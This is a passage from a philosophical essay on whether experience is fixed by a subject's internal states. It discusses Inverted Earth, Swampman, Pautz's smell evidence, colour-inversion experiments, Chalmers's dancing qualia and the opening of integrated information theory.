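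Lycan and Tye have both suggested why the traveller wouldn't notice. If the content of her experiences changes with her surroundings, the content of her memories should change too. She would then remember the Earth's sky as yellow, so it would seem to her that nothing had changed. *Qualia* argues more generally that how things seem to someone can change without her noticing. The point about memory is a reasonable defence, because it explains why her failure to notice isn't decisive. But, as Bartlett points out, it gives us no reason to think that the sky's appearance has changed.

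Tye gave up this line of defence because he could not say how the sky would look while the content was changing. The content can't plausibly switch overnight, so there would be a time when S was no longer definitely about blue and not yet definitely about yellow. Lycan isn't troubled by this. Bain argues in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* that externalists can overcome the difficulties whether they say the content changes or stays the same.

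Dretske has a simpler answer. He thinks S represents whatever it evolved to indicate, and moving to another planet doesn't change how the visual system evolved. The traveller's state therefore keeps representing blue, and she is wrong about the sky's colour for the rest of her life. The sky still looks blue to her, as Block says, but on this view the content of her experience hasn't changed either, so the case doesn't threaten representationalism.

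This answer doesn't help with a version in which nobody travels. Pautz describes two men, Harold on Earth and Twin Harold on Inverted Earth, whose species evolved separately but are intrinsically identical. The light on Inverted Earth has always been so odd that yellow objects there send "blue" light to the eye. Both men are in the same internal state, S, when they look at the sky, but S evolved to indicate blue in Harold and yellow in Twin Harold. Dretske's theory therefore implies that the sky looks blue to Harold and yellow to Twin Harold.

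The odd light replaces the lenses, so the two men are alike even in their eyes, and no one can trace the difference to a sense organ. But neither man undergoes a change that he could notice or fail to notice, so the defender loses the support Bartlett found in the traveller's reaction. The defender is left with only the conviction that two people who are exactly alike inside must have the same experience. For sight and hearing, where the sense organs differ, the defender still has to show that the subject of experience is the brain and not the whole body.

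### Swampman

Dretske's appeal to evolution makes his theory vulnerable to Davidson's Swampman case. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. On evolutionary theories, Swampman's states have no content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this result was the main thing that kept philosophers sympathetic to naturalism from adopting such theories. It adds that the theories might still allow Swampman to have experiences. Dretske can't allow this, because he derives experience from content. If Davidson and Swampman both look at a tomato, he has to say that Davidson sees red and Swampman experiences nothing.

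Pautz confirms that this follows from Dretske's theory and from Tye's historical version. Dretske and Tye both admit that the result is hard to believe, but Dretske argues that such intuitions have been wrong before. A piece of metal that came together by chance has no job of measuring fuel, so it isn't a fuel gauge even if it exactly duplicates one, though we might at first suppose that it is. Dretske thinks we may be making the same mistake about experience. Pautz suggests that opponents could reply that we stop thinking the accidental duplicate is a gauge once someone explains what a gauge is, but we still think that Swampman sees the tomato.

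Block extended the story in a 1998 review of Tye's work, which PhilPeople summarises. He allows that reasonable people can disagree about whether Swampman's states are about anything. But if Swampman and Swampwoman marry and have a child, Swampchild, Block expects reasonable people to accept that Swampchild has experiences when he talks, aloud or to himself. The story creates a problem for evolutionary theories even if we don't share that reaction. Selection would act on Swampman's descendants, and after enough generations their states would acquire functions. On Dretske's theory, experience would then begin at some generation, even if that generation's brains were just like Swampman's.

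This is a serious difficulty for Dretske, but it doesn't establish premise 4. Pautz distinguishes phenomenal internalism from a weaker claim, phenomenal localism, which says that what someone experiences during a period depends only on the state of the whole universe during that period. If the world had come into existence ten seconds ago, with people already looking at tomatoes, localism implies that those people would have the same experiences as we do. Dretske's theory implies that they would have none. But if an experience partly consisted in a present relation to the tomato in front of the viewer, localism could be true and internalism false.

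Swampman has no past, but he may have a tomato in front of him, so our conviction that he sees it supports localism at most. An externalist could accept that conviction by holding that content depends on a subject's present relations to things. Pautz thinks such a theory may be possible but hard to devise, because the standard accounts use the past or the future to settle what a state has the function of tracking. He also thinks that Dretske could reject localism. His three-year-old daughter can tell that something is a heart without knowing any evolutionary history, although it is a heart only because of that history. Likewise, you may know immediately that you are seeing red but know little about what seeing red depends on.

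### Whether character seems intrinsic

Some philosophers think premise 4 needs no argument. Horgan and Tienson say that reflective introspection makes it self-evident, and John Hawthorne calls it intuitive bedrock. *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia* similarly describes the standard view of qualia as the view that visual experiences of red have a distinct intrinsic property we can discover by introspection. On this view, you can't change whether someone has a headache or sees red just by changing things elsewhere.

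Pautz accepts phenomenal internalism but denies that it is obvious. Euclid believed that we see things by rays that leave the eye and fall on them. On that theory, two people with identical brains and souls could have different experiences because their rays fell on different shapes. Naive realists hold that when someone sees a tomato, her experience consists in direct awareness of the tomato's own redness, so what it is like depends on the tomato. Even sense datum theorists, who say that we are aware of mental images, usually treat those images as distinct from the subject. We can't dismiss all these theories at once, as we could if internalism were self-evident.

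Pautz also gives the example of someone watching a balloon deflate. Before we know anything about brains, it seems natural to say that her experience changes because she is aware of a new shape in front of her, not because of a change inside her. He concedes that a headache seems more like an intrinsic property. But for sight, which matters most in the dispute with the objector, intuition may count against premise 4.

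Some philosophers object to Dretske's view by appealing only to what seems possible. It seems possible for a brain that came into existence by accident, and has been kept alive in a vat without a body or any contact with the world, to have the experience of seeing a tomato. If this is possible, having the experience can't be identical with tracking anything. But it seems equally possible for someone to have that experience without any particular pattern of neural activity. Pautz concludes that materialists can't use such intuitions against Dretske without also using them against every other form of materialism, including their own. This applies to some critics of computational functionalism, such as Bishop and Nasuto, who identify each instance of consciousness with a physical process.

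Pautz suspects that philosophers find internalism obvious because they have long known that the brain is involved in experience. Jesse Prinz argues explicitly from that fact. He says every measurable change in experience goes with some measurable change in the nervous system, so only inner states matter. But when a person looks from a lemon to the sky, her brain changes from a state that normally tracks yellow to one that normally tracks blue. Her experience changes along with both her brain state and what it tracks, so the correlation fits Dretske's theory as well as Prinz's. To choose between them, we need cases in which the brain and the tracked properties don't change together.

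### Why two unlike molecules smell alike

Pautz finds such a case in smell. Citral and R-limonene both smell of citrus, though not in exactly the same way, while R-carvone smells of mint. Limonene and carvone are built on the same six-carbon ring and differ mainly in that carvone has an oxygen atom attached to the ring. Citral is an open chain. So limonene smells more like citral, even though its structure is more like carvone's.

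In 2009, James Howard and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging to record the patterns of brain activity that odours produce. According to Pautz, the more alike two odours smell, the more similar their patterns are. For example, citral and limonene produce similar patterns, and carvone produces a different one. He also cites a 2001 review which found that no measure of molecular similarity predicts how similar two substances smell. That finding covers only the measures available at the time. If chemists later found one that worked, we would need to ask whether it described a natural grouping of molecules or only how human noses respond to them.

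Pautz then imagines that humans had evolved slightly differently, so that the pattern for limonene resembled the pattern for carvone more than the one for citral, and people grouped limonene with mint. This different pattern would still have the function of indicating limonene, just as different words can mean the same thing in different languages. Pautz thinks the evidence shows that limonene would smell minty to these people. But Dretske's theory implies that it would smell of citrus, as it does to us, because their pattern and ours have the function of indicating the same molecule.

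There is similar evidence about pain and colour. Pautz reports that the intensity of a pain rises in proportion to the firing rate of certain neurons, whereas the size of the bodily disturbance predicts it very poorly. The evidence is weaker for shape and size. When a line looks twice as long, the length that the brain state has the function of indicating has also doubled, so the external property predicts the experience well. Pautz extends his conclusion to shape partly because nothing can look coloured without looking extended in space. This argument isn't very convincing, since different features of a single experience might depend on different things.

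Pautz (2013), in *The real trouble for phenomenal externalists*, made the empirical case against externalism at length, and David Hilbert and Colin Klein published a reply alongside it. Pautz (2014), in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism*, responded that both sides had missed the best argument against the view. He agrees with externalists that intuitions about brains in vats and inverted colours don't refute their view, but argues that it conflicts with decades of research in neuroscience and psychophysics, the study of how experience varies with physical stimuli.

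Hilbert had earlier developed an externalist theory of colour with Alex Byrne, which identifies a colour with a way of reflecting light. Surfaces that reflect light quite differently can look exactly the same, so Byrne and Hilbert have to count many different reflectances as one colour. An externalist could similarly say that citrus is a property shared by many unlike molecules. But if those molecules belong together only because they produce similar patterns in human brains, then the brain's response provides much of the explanation.

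Byrne argues that colours could be physical properties even if their physical similarities don't match the similarities we see. Papineau agrees in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* (2023). In the same way, the smell of limonene might be a property of the molecule, even if we find it more like the smell of citral than we would expect from their chemistry. Papineau objects to the further claim that physical properties give experiences their conscious character. If limonene and citral smell alike to us, for example, that likeness is part of what smelling them is like, and the molecules don't explain it. This objection seems right, and it is the main reason the data are a problem for Dretske.

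*In Defense of the Armchair* argues that empirical arguments against naive realism always depend on philosophical premises that naive realists reject. Pautz's argument also goes beyond the data. No one has tested people who evolved to indicate the same molecules with different neural patterns, so he has to assume, plausibly, that the link between patterns and smells in actual humans would hold in them too.

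If Pautz is right about this imagined population, the objector has a problem whether or not premise 4 is true. The two populations would have states with the function of indicating the same molecule, but limonene would smell of citrus to one and of mint to the other. So content, as Dretske understands it, wouldn't determine character. The case doesn't prove premise 4, however, because a brain might need a history of contact with the world to have any experiences at all, even if its neural patterns then determined which ones it had. Pautz makes a similar point against Prinz when he says that a brain state might produce an experience of something round only if it normally tracks round things.

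### Papineau on properties that represent nothing by nature

Papineau holds that what it is like to see a yellow ball is an intrinsic property of the person who sees it. The experience represents a yellow ball only because such experiences are associated with yellow balls in that person's surroundings. In other surroundings, the same experience could have represented something else or nothing. He therefore counts phenomenal character as a property of the vehicle, the state that does the representing, and not as one of its representational properties. He uses "yellow*" for the property a person has when seeing a lemon, to distinguish it from the lemon's property of being yellow.

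His main argument has two premises. First, having a conscious sensory property is a concrete fact with causes and effects. A flash of light causes an experience, which makes someone blink. Second, representing something is an abstract fact that can't be a cause or an effect, because it involves a relation to something like a proposition or an uninstantiated property, which exists outside space and time. He concludes that conscious sensory properties are not representational properties.

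Byrne objects that abstract things do appear in causal explanations. We can explain why there were three bangs by saying that the number of explosions was three. Papineau answers that the number is only a convenient way to describe the cause, which is the concrete fact that there was an explosion, and another, and another, and no more. He thinks the same is true in physics, where we use numbers to describe masses and lengths that don't depend on numbers.

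That answer may help the objector more than Papineau intends. A follower of Dretske could say that the abstract property of redness is also only a convenient way to describe the concrete fact that red things caused similar states in an animal's ancestors and that this helped them survive. Papineau considers similar replies and says that such messy properties don't look like the causes and effects of conscious states. He has a point, since what happened to someone's ancestors doesn't seem to be what makes her blink. But then his argument rests on that judgment, not on the claim that representation is abstract.

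Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish premise 4. An astronaut's weight depends on the planet she is standing on, but it is concrete and moves the needle on a scale. A property can therefore have causes and effects without being intrinsic. The argument rules out experiences that consist in relations to abstract things, but not the naive realist's view that seeing a tomato consists partly in a relation to the tomato. Papineau needs further reasons to reject that view.

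Byrne also asks how Papineau can describe someone who sees a yellow banana next to a yellow lemon, since there are two yellow things but only one person to have the property yellow*. Papineau says the person has one complex property, with parts that correspond to the banana, the lemon and their arrangement. Whether someone with that property also has the simpler property of seeing something yellow depends on whether the vehicle is built from parts that can recur in other experiences.

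Pautz claims that we can't fully describe seeing something round without mentioning roundness. Papineau denies this. He admits that his denial goes against common sense, but he thinks common sense is unreliable here. The moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, yet a coin at arm's length just covers it in both positions, and the coin looks the same size each time. So we can't simply match how big things look to the size of anything in the experience. This counts against the idea that parts of experiences have sizes and shapes. Pautz can accept that, because he claims only that the experience represents a shape.

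Pautz also argues that representational properties can be causes because they depend on physical ones, as many philosophers think mental properties in general do. Papineau accepts that dependent properties can be causes, but not that a relation to something abstract can be. When Pautz suggests that representation might not involve a relation to anything abstract, Papineau replies that he no longer understands what representing would be. Pautz's final position is that experiences represent shapes by a basic relation that nothing further explains. Papineau grants that this is coherent but describes it as a kind of magic.

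### If content comes from experience

Other philosophers agree with Papineau that character is intrinsic, but think that some content comes with it. According to this theory, called phenomenal intentionality, an experience of a tomato is about something round because of what the experience is like, not because of what the brain tracks. If that is right, the objector has the explanation backwards, since the experience's character explains this content and so can't be explained by it. Horgan, Tienson, Uriah Kriegel and Mendelovici defend versions of the theory. Pautz is sympathetic to it and would explain thought in the same way. He suggests that consciousness helps to determine what it is rational for someone to think, which in turn helps to determine what she believes and wants.

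Mendelovici supports the theory with the case of a brain in a vat connected to a computer. When the brain has an experience as of a yellow ball, the computer's registers are usually in a certain state. If an experience's content is whatever regularly accompanies it, the brain's experience is about that state of the registers, and it is correct. But Mendelovici thinks the brain is clearly mistaken about its situation, so the experience must also have a content that comes from its character, and the registers don't match that content.

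Papineau shares the intuition that the brain is mistaken, but he can't see what would make its experience fail to match the world. He doubts that experiences and physical things could resemble each other, and he presumes that Mendelovici wouldn't explain the mismatch by a lack of resemblance. If the experience were about whatever has the power to produce it, it would be correct, because the computer has that power, and Mendelovici wanted to avoid that result. He adds that theories based on links to the environment can explain the brain's mistake in their own ways.

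Phenomenal intentionality is also not independent evidence for premise 4. The usual argument for phenomenal intentionality assumes that a brain in a vat could have the experience of seeing a tomato without ever having had contact with round things, which Dretske would deny. Even if an experience has some content because of its character, it may also carry information in Dretske's sense. A defender of premise 4 would still need to show that this information doesn't affect what the experience is like, and Pautz's evidence about smell supports that claim better than phenomenal intentionality does.

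Pautz thinks that internalists face an unwelcome consequence if they say the brain in the vat has our experiences. If it has the experience of seeing a tomato, it represents roundness. But it has no physical connection to roundness that it doesn't also have to squareness, since we could attach it to a body and a world in which square things caused the same neural activity. Pautz concludes that representing roundness in experience can't be a physical relation to roundness. Internalists must then accept a large number of basic laws by which particular neural states give rise to experiences of particular shapes and colours. They needn't be dualists, because the physical facts might still guarantee the facts about experience, but nothing would explain why the laws hold.

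It also seems arbitrary that a given pattern of firing should produce an experience of something round rather than something square. Dretske's theory can avoid this arbitrariness because it explains the experience by the state's function of tracking round things. An internalist who wants a comparable explanation has to find something in the neural pattern itself, or in its relations to other patterns, that accounts for why it produces one experience and not another.

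## Whether the internal structure of information separates sight from hearing

A neural pattern might produce one experience rather than another because of its place among the system's other states. An objector who held that a state is visual because it is about light can use this idea to repair his view. He can say instead that the state is visual because of how it resembles and differs from the states around it. Blue, for example, would be the state that is similar to violet and unlike orange, and it would belong to sight because it and its neighbours form the pattern typical of sight. This version needs neither a camera nor an observer, and it is compatible with premise 4, since the pattern lies wholly inside the subject. It contradicts premise 1, that what happens inside a system does not settle whether its content is visual or auditory.

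### What the list of six numbers hides

The list 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200 could come from a row of pixels or from a series of pressure readings. But most images have two dimensions, and a list doesn't show that. If the numbers come from a camera that has two rows of three pixels and sends the top row first, the top of the image is dark and the bottom is bright. The third and fourth numbers, though consecutive in the list, come from opposite corners of the image, while the first and fourth come from pixels that touch. The image has seven pairs of pixels that share a side, while the series of pressure readings has five pairs of consecutive readings.

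The little processor uses none of this because it only subtracts each number from the next. A processor built for images would also compare each pixel with the one below it, and an engineer could see from its wiring that its inputs form a grid. She could also work this out from enough lists without seeing the wiring, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness and so the first and fourth numbers would tend to rise and fall together. Relabelling therefore can't turn the image processor into one for a series of pressure readings, just as it couldn't turn the ring of colours into the line of notes.

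But a grid need not be visual. The skin is also a surface, and six pressure sensors on it in two rows of three would have the same seven pairs of neighbours. A sound can also be laid out on a grid, with time along one side and frequency along the other. A ring isn't specific to one sense either. Hues run from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and the names of musical notes also repeat, because notes an octave apart sound alike. The objector needs a more detailed structure to tell the senses apart.

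### Quality spaces

In *A Theory of Sentience*, Clark (2000) defines a quality space as an ordering of the qualities that one sense presents, in which more similar qualities are closer together. Red is closer to orange than to green because it looks more like orange.

*Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes how researchers construct such a space. They ask people how similar pairs of stimuli seem and enter the answers in a table with a row and a column for each stimulus. An algorithm then places the stimuli as points whose distances match the answers as closely as possible. Some answers won't fit any arrangement of points. For instance, someone might find pink more like red than red is like pink, but the distance between two points is the same in both directions. The paper suggests more general mathematical structures for such cases.

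Clark uses red* for a property of the experience, much as Papineau uses yellow*, but he takes the idea from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars thought we form the idea of red* by analogy with the colours of objects, because red*, green* and the rest resemble and differ from one another in the same pattern as red, green and the other colours do. This helps the objector, who can describe red* by its place in the pattern without mentioning apples or light. But the analogy covers only the pattern and may leave out what red* is like.

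### Three states in a pattern

Suppose a system has three states, each equally different from the other two, and a second system has three states at the same distances. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to pair the states of one system with the states of the other. All six preserve every distance, so the structure doesn't determine which state in one system corresponds to which in the other.

Now suppose that in both systems A and B are 1 unit apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 2.5 apart. To score a pairing, we find the difference between each distance in the first system and the distance between the partners in the second. We then square the three differences and add them, so a perfect match scores zero.

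| Partners of A, B and C | Score if all distances are equal | Score if the distances are 1, 2 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 3.5 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 3.5 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 4.5 |

When the distances are unequal, the only perfect pairing matches each state with itself. B, for example, must be paired with itself because it is the only state whose distances to the others are 1 and 2.

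Knowing how much three experiences, A, B and C, differ from one another doesn't tell us what B is like. We can plot A at (0, 0), B at (0.65, 0.76) and C at (2.5, 0), which after rounding puts A and B 1 apart, B and C 2 apart, and A and C 2.5 apart. The points could be three shades of blue, if the axes measure how different they look in lightness and saturation, or three tones, if the axes measure how different they sound in pitch and loudness. Someone who knew only the distances couldn't tell whether the subject was seeing or hearing.

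A structuralist, who thinks that relations fix the character of an experience, can reply that three states are too few. The whole range of colours may have a structure that no set of tones shares, just as the unequal triangle has only one perfect pairing. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) suggest also collecting comparisons between senses. Someone might find a tone similar to a certain colour, but would generally find it more like other tones, so the tones and colours would form separate groups. They add that the more of an experience's relations we know, the more uniquely those relations characterise it.

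This is a good reply to the claim that structure can't tell a person's seeing from her hearing. It is less successful at explaining what seeing is like, because it only gives seeing a unique place in a pattern. *Can qualia be geometric?* distinguishes "colorness", the organisation that all colours share, from the particular colour that occupies a position within it. But to connect this structured content to experience, the theory also relies on how the system accesses and uses it, so even a theory designed around structure includes more than a set of distances.

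### Colour inversion

The philosopher John Locke raised the possibility that two people's colour experiences could be systematically swapped. Allen's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* describes a version in which a tomato looks to one person the way grass looks to the other, and vice versa, though both call the tomato red.

Whether such an exchange would affect judgements of similarity depends on how symmetrically the colours are arranged. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue lie at the corners of a square, in that order, with more similar colours closer together. Of the 24 ways to arrange them, eight preserve every distance between colours. One of the eight exchanges red and green and leaves yellow and blue where they are. A person with this inversion would judge the similarities among the four colours the same way as everyone else.

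Real colours are not perfectly symmetrical. The most intense yellow is much lighter than the most intense blue. If someone saw yellow things as blue and blue things as yellow, she would say that a ripe lemon was closer in colour to coal than to snow, and we would notice. So experiments can rule out some inversions, though not one that preserves every relation between colours.

### Matching colours without using their names

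Researchers who compare people's colour experiences usually assume that one person's experience of a red patch corresponds to another's experience of the same patch. Kawakita and colleagues dropped this assumption. They collected judgements about pairs of 93 colours online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour blind, and checked the reports with an online test. Nobody judged more than 162 of the 4,371 pairs, which included pairs of identical colours, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time to construct a colour space for each group.

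They then looked for the best match between two groups' spaces using only the distances within each. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair 93 colours one to one, too many to check, so they used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. This method searches for a match with a low score of the kind shown in the table of three states, but lets a colour match several others with different probabilities. They used the colours' identities only afterwards, to check how often the match was correct. The table gives averages over 20 random pairs of groups.

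| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Matching typical and colour-blind groups failed even though their distances between colours were fairly similar overall, with a correlation of 0.66 in one example. In simulations, the researchers found that structures with correlations of about 0.7 could match almost perfectly or no better than chance. They think the match failed here because reds and greens are close together for colour-blind people and far apart for others.

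We can use these results to test for inversion. Suppose everyone in one group saw red things as green and green things as red, and this changed some of the distances. The method would tend to pair one group's red patches with the other group's green ones and count these pairs as errors. The high rates of correct matches are evidence against such a difference between groups of people with typical vision.

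These group results are much weaker evidence about individuals. Even if all 128 people in a group judged 162 pairs, there would be fewer than five judgements for each pair of colours. If one person in ten were inverted, both groups would contain some inverted people, and their averages could still match. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person, and they plan to collect them. Zimnicki and Rogers have already found some evidence of individual differences in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*. They fitted a separate three-dimensional space to each participant's judgements of 58 colours, and these personal spaces improved their predictions of judgements they had held back.

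Language might also explain some of the agreement, since people could judge similarity partly by what they know about colour words. Moriguchi's team at Kyoto University tested children as well as adults. In the university's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Moriguchi is surprised that the structures were consistent across ages, although children's understanding of colour names changes greatly as they grow up. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that noisier data from younger children can explain the small age differences the study did find. They also think it is unclear whether the results reveal anything about what colours are like.

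Brain responses to colour also have features in common across people. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people who saw reds, greens and yellows. From these common features, the researchers could predict which colour a person was looking at. Bartels says the results can't show how it feels to see red.

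Kawakita and colleagues are similarly cautious. They regard matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They note that the colour structures of large language models can also match those of people, as *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* reports, but they don't conclude that the models see colours. Allen makes the same point about language models. So the experiments support a shared human colour structure, but the claim that people who share it have the same experiences needs a philosophical argument.

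### Newman's objection

Some structuralists hold that an experience is nothing more than its place in the structure. The philosopher Holger Lyre says that each experience depends on all the others, according to Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026). If red is whatever has red's relations to the other colours, an inversion that preserves all those relations changes nothing.

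An older debate about physics raises a difficulty for this view. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, and in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it. Given enough objects, we can define a relation among them that has any structure we want. For example, we can define a relation among three coins in a drawer that puts the first and second 1 unit apart, the second and third 2 apart, and the first and third 2.5 apart. The coins then have the structure of the three tones, but we have learned only that there are three coins. Putnam did something similar when he grouped a rock's physical states to match an automaton.

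A structuralist could reply that the relation has to be felt resemblance. This excludes the coins, but it makes the explanation partly circular. The felt resemblance between blue and violet is itself part of what experience is like, so the structuralist would be explaining one part of the character of experience by another.

The objector does better to choose a physical relation, such as how often the system confuses one state with another. Nobody can make two states easy to confuse just by defining a relation between them, so this choice answers Newman's point, much as the transistor example answered the claim that we can group voltages as we like. But the three blues could also be confused with one another at the same rates as the three tones. Choosing a physical relation makes the structure a real feature of the system, but doesn't show that the structure determines the quality of the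 experience.

Williams (2024), in *Grounded Computation & Consciousness*, argues that the internal structure of information doesn't separate sight from hearing. A sighted person who knows cobalt blue and royal blue can imagine a shade between them, but someone blind from birth can't, even if she learns that the shade lies between the other two. Williams concludes that relations alone can't describe what an experience is like. A structuralist can answer that knowing about a structure is different from having states with that structure, just as knowing how a fever works doesn't raise anyone's temperature. That seems right, so the example leaves open whether having such states would be enough to have the experience.

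### Dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995) gives an argument that internal structure might be enough to separate sight from hearing. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, he defends the principle of organisational invariance, which says that if a system has experiences, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation gives the number of components, the number of states each can be in, how each component's state depends on the inputs and on the earlier states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on those states. It leaves out what the components are made of. It has to be detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, which for a brain probably means describing individual neurons.

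Chalmers argues for the principle by supposing that it is false and deriving an implausible result. If it is false, a woman could see an apple as red while a silicon system with the same organisation sees it as blue. We can construct a series of systems between them by replacing her neurons with equivalent chips, a tenth of the brain at a time. Since red and blue are very different, at least one step must make a noticeable difference. For simplicity, we can suppose it is the first, so that a system with a tenth of her neurons replaced sees blue.

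Surgeons now install the chips for that tenth in the woman's head, next to the neurons that do the same job, and add a switch. When they flip it, the chips take over from the neurons and the apple she sees changes from red to blue. When they flip it back, she sees red again. She doesn't remark on the changes or even pause, because her organisation is the same throughout. Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could fail to notice such a change. He concludes that the silicon system would have seen red all along.

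He uses a related argument, called fading qualia, against the idea that the silicon system would have no experiences. If that were so, someone with half her neurons replaced might see only a pale pink while sincerely insisting that she saw bright red. She would be wrong about nearly all her experiences, even though her reasoning worked perfectly.

The argument from dancing qualia also applies to sight and hearing. Suppose a silicon system with the same organisation as the woman's brain heard middle C where she saw blue. Then switching between some part of her brain and its silicon replacement would change her experience markedly without her noticing. So if the argument works, organisation determines both which sense an experience belongs to and which colour she sees.

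We can also adapt the argument to challenge the objector's original view. Suppose a switch connects a conscious version of the little processor to a camera or a microphone, and the same numbers arrive from both. If its experience depended on the current source of the numbers, flipping the switch would change seeing into hearing, and nothing inside could register the change. Dretske can avoid this result because he thinks content depends on evolutionary history, which the switch doesn't alter. Chalmers concedes that his argument doesn't rule out a dependence on history. He finds such a dependence implausible because the distant past would affect present experience without leaving any trace in the system's present structure. But Dretske already rejects a similar intuition in the case of Swampman.

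Chalmers also acknowledges that his argument doesn't rule out an inversion so slight that each step is unnoticeable, such as from dark red to a slightly darker red. He can't avoid this by replacing half the brain at once, because flipping the switch might then create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. He admits that the argument can't rule out an effect of speed on experience either, because a much faster circuit wouldn't work with the rest of the brain. He regards these possibilities as arbitrary, and none of them supports the view that silicon would turn sight into hearing.

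Even if the principle is true, it gives the objector only limited support. Functional organisation includes every causal connection among the neurons, so it is far more detailed than a table of similarities. Two systems can have matching colour spaces and very different organisations, as people and language models do. Chalmers also claims only that organisation determines experience by a law of nature, and he thinks we can coherently conceive of the same organisation with different experiences or none. If he is right, the brain's organisation would settle whether someone sees or hears, but studying it wouldn't show us why it produces one experience rather than the other.

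### Information with two aspects

Searle thought the argument assumed what it was supposed to prove. In an exchange with Chalmers that The New York Review of Books printed in May 1997, he objected to the word "notice". If noticing is functional, the woman trivially doesn't notice, because her functional organisation hasn't changed. If noticing is conscious, Chalmers has to show that it can't change while the organisation stays the same, which is the point in dispute. Searle had earlier imagined a patient who goes blind as chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object.

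Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could be this new belief. The remaining neurons fire just as they would have without the chips, and Searle doesn't suppose that the chips are responsible for the belief. This is a strong reply to someone who holds, as Searle does, that brain processes cause mental states. An opponent would do better to say that the woman's experience changes without her noticing in any sense. Chalmers has shown that this would be strange, but he admits he hasn't proved it impossible.

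Searle and Chalmers also disagreed about information. Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* had explored the idea that information has both a physical and a phenomenal aspect. On this view, when a physical system can be in any of several different states, each state may come with an experience from a corresponding set. In a reply on his website, Chalmers explains that he left open whether this holds for all information or only some, and that he thinks the view is more likely wrong than right.

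If all information had an experiential aspect as well as a physical one, even a thermostat would have experiences. Chalmers imagined a thermostat with three states and therefore three simple experiences. He compared them to black, white and grey, but added that even this comparison gives them too much structure. The two-aspect view implies that the thermostat's three experiences differ, but not what any of them is like. So the view can explain why an experience is visual only if the structure of the information is enough to explain it.

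Searle objected that information exists only relative to an observer. Tree rings, he said, are information about a tree's age only to someone who can interpret them, and without observers everything contains information of some kind. Chalmers answered that everything has mass too, yet the sun's particular mass explains its strong gravity. He argues that a system's particular organisation and information are what matter, and that they are objective facts. His answer is convincing, and the tree rings don't count against it, because Searle's example concerns what the rings are about. The two-aspect view concerns differences among a system's states, which exist whether or not the states are about anything.

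Chalmers himself rejects the idea that the universe consists of pure information, because he thinks it must also have some intrinsic nature. Newman similarly objected that we learn too little from structure alone. Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that consciousness is the intrinsic side of physical states that physics describes only from outside. In that case, information could explain why blue resembles violet more than it resembles orange, but what blue is like would come from the intrinsic nature of whatever has the information. Integrated information theory instead identifies the experience with the structure itself.

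## Integrated information theory's attempt to define information without an observer

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004, and he and others have revised it several times since. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that experience exists and list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. An experience exists for the subject who has it. It is specific, so it feels one way and not another. It is a single whole, it has definite borders, and it has a structure made up of parts and the relations between them. The researchers then ask what a physical system must be like to account for these properties. For example, because an experience exists for its subject, they require the system to have causes and effects within itself.

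Albantakis and colleagues call this step an inference to a good explanation, so it is only as strong as the explanation it leads to. It isn't a deduction, because someone could agree that experiences exist but hold that they have no effects, as Francis Fallon notes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*.

### What a network's present state fixes

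Suppose a network has two units, A and B, which can each be on or off, and at every step each unit copies the other. Right now A is on and B is off. One step ago A must have been off and B on, and one step from now A will be off and B on again. In IIT, information consists of constraints like these, which a system's present state places on its own past and future. These constraints needn't concern anything outside the system.

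To measure them, a researcher sets the network to each of its possible states and records how probable every next state is. The results form a table called a transition probability matrix. For the effect of the present state on the next one, Albantakis and colleagues define intrinsic information as

p(next | present) × log₂ [p(next | present) / p(next)],

where p(next) is the probability of the next state averaged over all possible starting states, with equal weight for each. The copying network has four possible states, and only one of them leads to "A off, B on". The average is therefore ¼, while the probability given the present state is 1, so the result is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A similar calculation for the past also gives 2 bits. The first factor lowers the score when the outcome is uncertain. If each unit copied the other correctly only nine times in ten, the likeliest next state would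 have a probability of 0.81, and the result would be 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.25), or about 1.37 bits.

This measure can differ greatly from Shannon information. If both units start on, they stay on forever. Someone who only watched them would have no uncertainty to reduce, so a Shannon measure based on the observed frequencies would be zero. The intrinsic information would still be 2 bits, because the units would have behaved differently if someone had set them differently.

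A large amount of intrinsic information isn't enough, because an experience is a single whole. IIT therefore also requires the system to be more than a collection of separate parts. This is tested by replacing each signal between the parts with a random one, equally likely to be on or off. The table compares the copying network with two others, all starting with A on and B off.

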